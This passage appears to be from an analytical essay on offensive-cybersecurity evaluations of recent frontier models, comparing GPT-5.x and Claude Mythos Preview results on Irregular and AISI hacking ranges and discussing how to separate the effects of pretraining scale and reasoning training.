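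The next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first that OpenAI treated as High on cybersecurity, the level below Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as combining GPT-5.2-Codex's coding performance with GPT-5.2's reasoning and professional knowledge. It passed four more scenarios than GPT-5.2-Codex on OpenAI's range, but Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found it "materially similar" to both earlier models and reported that it repeatedly failed to adapt when its first assumptions were wrong.

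Irregular's later tests showed clearer progress. Its *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a meaningful increase in most categories, with weaker results on long sequences. In a harder set of 11 long scenarios, GPT-5.5 solved 7 and GPT-5.4 solved 5. GPT-5.5's average success rate was 26%, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4, so its main gain was in reliability.

Persistence can't fully explain GPT-5.5's results, though. According to OpenAI's summary, Irregular found that the model sometimes completed tasks requiring niche knowledge that most expert attackers lack. Much of that knowledge presumably came from pretraining. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 spend several days at a time searching widely used software for unknown weaknesses. It found promising faults but never built a complete working attack. OpenAI says the main obstacle had shifted from the breadth of the model's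 search to its judgement about which faults deserved more work.

### The UK government's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, ran GPT-5.5 on its own set of hacking challenges before the model's release. The set has 95 tasks, according to The Decoder. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert-level tasks within five attempts and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, which is consistent with 19 and 15 tasks out of 21. GPT-5.5's result was the highest AISI had recorded, but the margins of error were 13 points for GPT-5.5 and 20 for GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.5 solved the same tasks as GPT-5.4 plus four more, two equally good models would show a gap this large 12.5% of the time.

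AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, about 20 hours of work for an expert. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI reported when it released GPT-5.5 that the model finished 1 of 10 runs, while Axios cites later AISI figures of 2 of 10. The difference from Mythos Preview means very little, because a model with a true success rate of 30% would finish two or fewer of 10 runs 38% of the time.

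The first success on such a long task could also reflect a small gain in reliability rather than a sudden jump in skill. In the toy model where one uncorrected mistake ruins a run, a system that gets 90% of steps right finishes all 32 steps only 3.4% of the time, and will most likely fail ten runs in a row. A system that gets 96% right finishes 27% of the time. Earlier models that never completed the network, including GPT-5.4, might have been only a few percentage points less reliable at each step.

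GPT-5.5 failed a separate AISI simulation of an industrial control system. AISI also noted that its simulated corporate network had no active defenders and that the attacker started with access to it. These caveats matter for judging how dangerous the model is, but the amount of computation used in testing matters more for the question about training. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a challenge and 100 million for each run on the network. Performance was still rising at those limits, so a score depends partly on how many tokens the tester allows.

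According to The Decoder, AISI thinks the hacking abilities first seen in Mythos Preview are a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. This is an informed judgement, but AISI based it on observing finished models and could not vary their training. Pretraining could still have contributed under this view, since a larger base model could improve all three.

### Whether any of these models is the missing one

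GPT-5 probably had less pretraining than GPT-4.5, if Epoch AI is right about its compute. It is less clear how much GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had, because this can't be determined from their hacking results. In September 2025, Epoch predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs, and that "GPT-6" would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training had taken little extra compute to expand while it was a small share of the total, and that this advantage would run out within about a year. That forecast is about a later flagship, so it isn't evidence about GPT-5.5.

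Even if GPT-5.5 were known to have an enormous base model, its scores wouldn't show how pretraining scale and reasoning training combine. Its score on the professional challenges is already close to 100%. Suppose a smaller reasoning model with otherwise identical training scored 90%. If a larger base added one point, the score would be 91%, and if it doubled the score, the result would be capped at 100%, only nine points higher. Harder tests leave more room for a difference to show, but GPT-5.5 differs from GPT-5.4 in too many undisclosed ways for their scores to isolate the effect of size.

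The four-model comparison is therefore still needed, but giving both base models "the same" reasoning training could mean giving them equal compute or equal practice. If the larger model uses five times as much computation per token, equal compute gives it only a fifth of the practice, while equal practice requires five times as much compute. The same problem arises in testing, where an equal number of tokens gives the larger model more computation. A researcher would have to report results both for equal compute and for equal numbers of tokens. It would also help to include a copy of each base model whose only further training was practice with tools.

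All of these models would need to attempt the same unpublished challenges in the same harness, with enough challenges to tell the two accounts apart. With the early scores, the adding account predicted 14% for a larger o1 and the multiplying account predicted 26%. Even if both predictions were exact, it would take almost 80 challenges to have an 80% chance of distinguishing them at the usual 5% significance threshold. The predictions are far from exact because they depend on three other scores that also have errors, so the real number is considerably higher.
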